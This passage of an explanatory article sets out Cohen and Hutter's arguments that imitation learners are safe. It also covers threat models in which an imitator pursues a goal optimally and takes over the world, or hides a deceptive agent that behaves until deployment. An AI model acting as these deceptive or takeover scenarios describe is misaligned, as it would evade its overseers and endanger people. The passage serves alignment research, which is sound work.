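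The cautious imitator that Cohen and his co-authors propose as a remedy does depend on the ideal-learner reading. As long as the demonstrator's true policy stays in the top set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Any agent within a given divergence of the imitator is then within the same divergence of the demonstrator. Cohen and his co-authors don't know how to approximate such an imitator with a practical amount of computation. Where mistakes could be catastrophic, they are also reluctant to rely on a group of trained networks without a strong argument that the group covers every important hypothesis.

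### Why imitation alone could be safe

In the same year, Cohen and Hutter argued that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow extinction if they did. An imitator that caused extinction would therefore be easy to tell apart from any human, while an advanced imitator should imitate well.

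This argument doesn't by itself rule out a malign hypothesis, which also imitates well at first. Cohen and Hutter therefore also answer six arguments for how an imitator could go wrong, including Christiano's and one from David Krueger. Krueger suggested that "achieve X in the best possible way" may be a simpler description of a person's actions than "achieve X as a human would". An imitator might then pursue X in the best possible way, which could include taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a hypothesis has to fit all the training data, and that people's actions are easy to distinguish from perfect plans. They add that a hypothesis that switched to perfect planning in a few special contexts would be more complicated.

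Cohen and Hutter also consider an imitator that contains a deceptive agent of the kind Hubinger describes. To do well in training, such a network must contain a part that works out what a human would do. Until deployment, the agent only approves that part's output, and a component that always approves would work equally well. They therefore expect gradient descent to put the agent's parameters to better use. They admit that the argument is not decisive, because the two parts may share parameters in some architectures.

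The answer is similar if we consider parameter volume. If approval needs no calculation, the parameters that would have made up the agent can take many other values, so the honest function takes up more of parameter space. Hubinger could reply that the network has no separate imitating part and uses the same planning to predict people and to pursue its own goal. Removing the agent would then also remove the ability to predict.

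Cohen and Hutter consider imitators safe but warn against using one as a base model. These claims are consistent because they concern different ways of choosing actions. Sampling from an imitator produces each behaviour with roughly the probability the imitator assigns it, so a behaviour with a probability of $2^{-300}$ will in practice never happen. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high reward, and it can make that same behaviour routine if the agent is allowed to diverge from the imitator by 300 bits. Safe imitation therefore requires catastrophic behaviour to be very improbable, while safely training the imitator for reward requires it to be so improbable that making it routine would take more bits of divergence than the agent is allowed in total.
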